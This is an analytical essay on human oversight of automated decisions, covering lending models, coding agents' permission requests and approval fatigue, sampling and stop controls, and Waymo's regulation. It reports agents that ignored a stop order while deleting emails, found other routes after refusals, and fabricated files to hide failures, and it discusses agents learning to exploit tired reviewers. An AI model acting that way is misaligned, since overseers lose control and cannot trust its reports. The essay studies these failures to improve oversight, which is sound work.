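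People who appeal are an unusual group, however, because they must know about the decision, suspect a mistake, and have the time and confidence to object. Of the 40 recent movers whom the lender refuses each month, perhaps one in twenty would appeal. Two appeals a month would take far longer to reveal a pattern than the 20 overrides that officers might make if they reviewed every file. Nobody seems to have measured how much a credit model learns from appeals. An institution may also learn nothing from them, as in Robodebt, where tribunals repeatedly rejected averaging and the government went on using it. If a person hears appeals and can reverse the result, people still take part in decisions, but at a later stage and in far fewer cases.

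An outside auditor can examine things that the lender's staff take for granted, such as whether the software reads addresses correctly. But an auditor who has only the lender's data also can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between comparing groups' approval rates, which anyone with the records can do, and comparing how often the lender wrongly refuses good customers in each group, which depends on repayments it never saw. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent both the accuracy and the fairness of lending models for applicants as a whole. An auditor might therefore find that the lender refuses recent movers twice as often as other people but not know how many of those refusals were wrong.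 To find out, the auditor would need the power to make the lender approve some applicants by lottery.

Sometimes the missing outcomes of rejected cases become visible later without any intervention. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) applies this idea to automated trading, where a firm can follow what happens after it rejects a trade. A lender can follow a refused applicant only if the applicant borrows elsewhere and the lender can see the repayment record. It therefore learns only about applicants whom another lender accepted, possibly for a different amount or at a different rate. There may be very few of these applicants if every lender buys the same score, as many German lenders did from SCHUFA. The lender also has to wait, perhaps for years, and needs a lawful way to see the credit records of people who never became its customers.

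### What remains of "only"

A system can still get feedback when no person makes the final decision, so the feedback claim is false as worded. The lender can discover that a fifth of its refusals are mistaken by approving 50 applicants at random, which measures this better than any reviewer's overrides would. Two models that disagree can narrow down the missing outcomes much as two officers can, and a police force can correct its crime figures by reweighting them. A model needs evidence about the people it would turn away and the situations its own actions create, and human overrides are one source of that evidence.

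Some of these methods still depend on people disagreeing with the model, but those people do not make the final decision. The driver in the kart experiment and the specialists who reviewed cardiac arrests corrected a model on cases they did not decide. The claim therefore conflates disagreeing with the model and making the final decision.

Human overrides have an advantage over random assignment where randomizing would be indefensible. Hospitals should not withhold an effective treatment at random to improve their data, and few courts would release violent suspects at random. In these settings, the best evidence about a model's refusals may come from cases where doctors and judges overrode them for their own reasons. This may be the only evidence available, though it is biased by how they chose which refusals to override.

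People can also find out things that nobody thought to record. A lottery might show that several recent movers repaid, but someone would still have to contact them to learn why the model misjudged them. A call like the officer's to the nurse doesn't require the officer to own the decision, because someone could make it during a review, an appeal or an investigation months later. But a call before the refusal may allow the nurse to keep her flat.

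## When there are too many decisions for people to review

An officer can phone the nurse before refusing her only if there is time. AI agents, which are models that carry out many steps by themselves, leave less time for such checks. Suppose the lender has an agent handle tasks for each application, such as collecting documents, updating records and writing to the applicant. If the agent takes 30 steps for each of 10,000 applications a month, it takes 300,000 steps in total. Approving each step would take 2,500 hours at 30 seconds a step, or the monthly working time of about 19 people.

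But the lender still refuses only 1,000 applicants a month, so officers can own those refusals. They can't also read the 300,000 steps, any of which may have put a mistake in the file they are reviewing. Most of the evidence on how people cope with this volume comes from programmers, whose coding agents ask for permission before running commands.

### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code, a coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may review plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with, and most commands are harmless. The approval rate alone is not enough to tell whether users review requests carefully, and the same is true of loan officers who rarely override the model.

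Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, commissioned an experiment on whether people refuse dangerous permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). The testers refused only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

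The testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also weren't protecting their own work. But even if programmers at their own companies did three times as well, they would catch less than half of what the check caught.

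Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed approval requests or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the agent asked, but its request didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

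*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that some of these approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust. This matters for any tool that uses past approvals to predict what its user will allow.

### How developers supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They wrote instructions and agreed on a plan with it beforehand, then reviewed the result. They found it slow to check code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed one problem, they had to check everything again in case it had changed something else.

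Some developers read every line, especially when the code would become part of a larger system. Others assumed that the agent had followed the plan if the plan was good, and that the code was correct if it passed its tests. They also trusted the agent more in unfamiliar areas, where they were least able to check its work. One developer had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

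Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Longer tasks leave more to review. In a survey reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 12 of 21 experienced users worried about losing their understanding of their own code, and 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones.

Experienced users of Claude Code let it run without approvals more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more. They stop it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for new users, according to Anthropic figures reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). They have moved from approving individual actions (in the loop) to monitoring the work and intervening when needed (on the loop), though the figures don't show whether they catch more mistakes this way.

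### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this situation gets worse by itself. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and the tired overseer's approvals may then make the agent harder to oversee. Some steps in the argument have much better support than others.

| Step in the argument | Evidence |
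| --- | --- |
| Agents ask for so many approvals that people stop examining them | Good. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, and fewer in longer sessions |
| People who rely on AI lose the skill they need to judge its work | Mixed. The two colonoscopy studies disagreed, for example |
| Developers treat approvals as a sign that the agent did well | Partial. They commonly train models on human feedback and track users' disapproval, but may not reward an agent for each permission it gets |
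| The agent learns to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim | Conjecture, based partly on chatbots that flatter their users |
| People then examine its work even less | Conjecture |

Mitchell and colleagues call the feedback loop "potential". A developer could test it by training one agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from tired ones, then having fresh reviewers look for planted errors in both agents' work.

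The approvals would make poor training data. If a developer had used the clicks of Anthropic's testers as labels, the developer would have labeled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands acceptable. A lender has the same problem when its officers defer to a credit model. But a credit model only produces a score, whereas an agent may also write the explanation that its overseer reads, so training on approvals could make the explanation more persuasive without making the action any better. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed their failures, such as by fabricating files. That is a good reason to compare an agent's summary with the raw record of what it did, but it isn't evidence that the agents learned to mislead from tired reviewers' approvals.

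One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. The objection has some support, since experienced users interrupt agents more often and so have at least changed how they supervise them.

Of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose, separating roles seems especially useful. They would give the job of oversight to someone who doesn't benefit from the approval. A programmer waiting for an agent to finish has a reason to approve whatever it requests, and a loan officer would too if their bonus depended on the number of completed files. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that tracking reviewers' speed and disagreement is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge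 performance.

### Choosing what a person decides

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that commercial agents often give users only one alternative to constant permission requests, which is an automated reviewer that users have little or no control over. An organisation that deploys its own agent has other options and can combine them.

**A person decides every irreversible action.** *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes systems that classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. The software blocks the most dangerous actions, allows the safest and sends the rest to a person. At the lender, an officer would decide refusals and demands for early repayment, while the agent would update records on its own. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

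This works only if the software classifies actions correctly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a language model that sorted software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Simulated bans on each category failed to block 14 per cent of the tools that belonged in it. People can also misjudge what is reversible. The lender can withdraw a refusal in a minute, but the flat the nurse wanted may already belong to someone else.

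**A person sets limits in advance.** Yan also had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another decided only the actions that a model referred to them. The third group began by writing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

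| Group | Share of unrequested actions blocked |
| --- | --- |
| Decided every action | 59.6% |
| Decided actions referred by a model | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules first | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules did worst because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. They wrote only 16 "never" rules, which blocked everything they covered. In the second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to people, who approved 46 per cent of them. Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since most people in every group were happy for the assistant to phone the airport. The comparison is also less reliable because Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the random assignment had ended.

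Limits therefore work best when they are firm. The lender could forbid its agent to send a refusal or to raise anyone's monthly payment by more than $50, and make one committee member accountable for those limits. It could also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed environment where it can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission requests by 84 per cent. But an agent can stay within every limit and still do something nobody wanted. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent found another way to carry on.

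**A person checks a random sample.** If a share p of an agent's actions are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error among n randomly chosen actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong. Checking 300 actions has about a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰), and checking 3,000 has about a 95 per cent chance. These figures barely change whether the agent takes 300,000 actions a month or 3 million, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the agent's work. At two minutes each, 3,000 checks take 100 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for approving everything. If those 3,000 checks find no errors, the lender can be fairly confident that fewer than about one action in 1,000 is wrong.

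Sampling measures the error rate but protects few applicants. At one error per 1,000 actions, 300,000 actions a month would include 300 errors, and a sample of 3,000 would contain about three of them. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every error. If checkers caught only 13.6 per cent of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, 3,000 checks would find at least one only about a third of the time. The lender should therefore give checkers enough time and check a larger share of the actions that could do serious harm.

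**A person can stop the agent and reverse what it did.** This takes little effort until something goes wrong, but someone has to notice the problem. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent mid-task was unreliable, and one usually had to stop it and start again. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. A stop control should therefore cut off the agent's access to other systems instead of relying on the agent to obey. Reversal also has limits, since the lender can restore a record from a backup but can't unsend a letter.

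### A company that answers for its cars

Waymo runs taxis without human drivers. No person approves each turn, so its service is a test of whether a company and its regulators can provide accountability without a human deciding each case.

Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that, by Waymo's count, its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That is a strong argument against putting a person back in charge of every journey, but a good average can hide a fault that appears only in certain conditions.

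Waymo's cars kept driving into freeway lanes that were closed for construction. The company paused freeway rides in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says nobody was hurt on Route 101 and there was no collision.

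Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It also issued two more recalls, covering closed lanes and police hand signals. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they affect all 4,488 of its vehicles. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before it can return to California's freeways. Until then, it will test there with a trained specialist in the car, so a person will again be present in the conditions that the software handled badly.

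Waymo and its regulators together perform several functions of accountability. The company must explain its faults to a forum, the DMV can impose consequences before anyone is hurt, and a software update can correct every car. California emergency officials can also order a company to keep its fleet out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

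Regulators also check whether a correction worked. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025 because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into that recall on 6 November 2026 because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully installed.

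A recall or permit restriction does not require a named person to answer for the decision to resume freeway service. It also does not compensate an injured pedestrian or give the pedestrian an explanation, so the pedestrian has to turn to an insurer or a court.

### Whether this would work for loans and jobs

The arrangement depends on conditions that driving meets unusually well.

| Condition | Driverless car | Refused loan | Dismissed worker |
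| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone notices the error | Police, passengers or anyone with a camera | Possibly nobody | The worker |
| Others can tell that it was an error | The car was in a closed lane | Only by seeing whether similar applicants repay | Often only after hearing the worker's account |
| There is a human record to compare with | Crash rates of human drivers | Officers' wrongful refusals are mostly unobserved | Managers' wrongful dismissals are hard to count |
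| The company can correct it | An update reaches every car | The lender can reopen old refusals if it knows which to reopen | The employer can reinstate the worker, who may have lost months of pay |

How quickly regulators respond also matters. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the incident on Route 101, but the Dutch fine against Uber came years after the deactivations it covered, too late to help drivers who had needed the work.

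For loans, a regulator could create most of the missing conditions. It could require the lender to approve some refused applicants by lottery and publish the estimated rate of wrongful refusals. It could also take the power to suspend automated refusals within days for a particular group, such as people who have recently moved. The lender would name the person who decided to switch the system on, and an officer would hear objections. With these measures, the lender could reasonably answer for loan refusals that no person had decided, at least where a quick correction would repair most of the harm. Without them, nobody could check a lender's claim that its record was as good as Waymo's.

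An employer can seldom say that it has too many dismissals to review. If it dismissed 300 people a year and spent two hours reviewing each case, the reviews would take 600 hours, less than half of one person's working year. An AI agent may have collected more evidence than a manager can read, but before dismissing a warehouse worker, the manager can still ask her why her scanner was idle.
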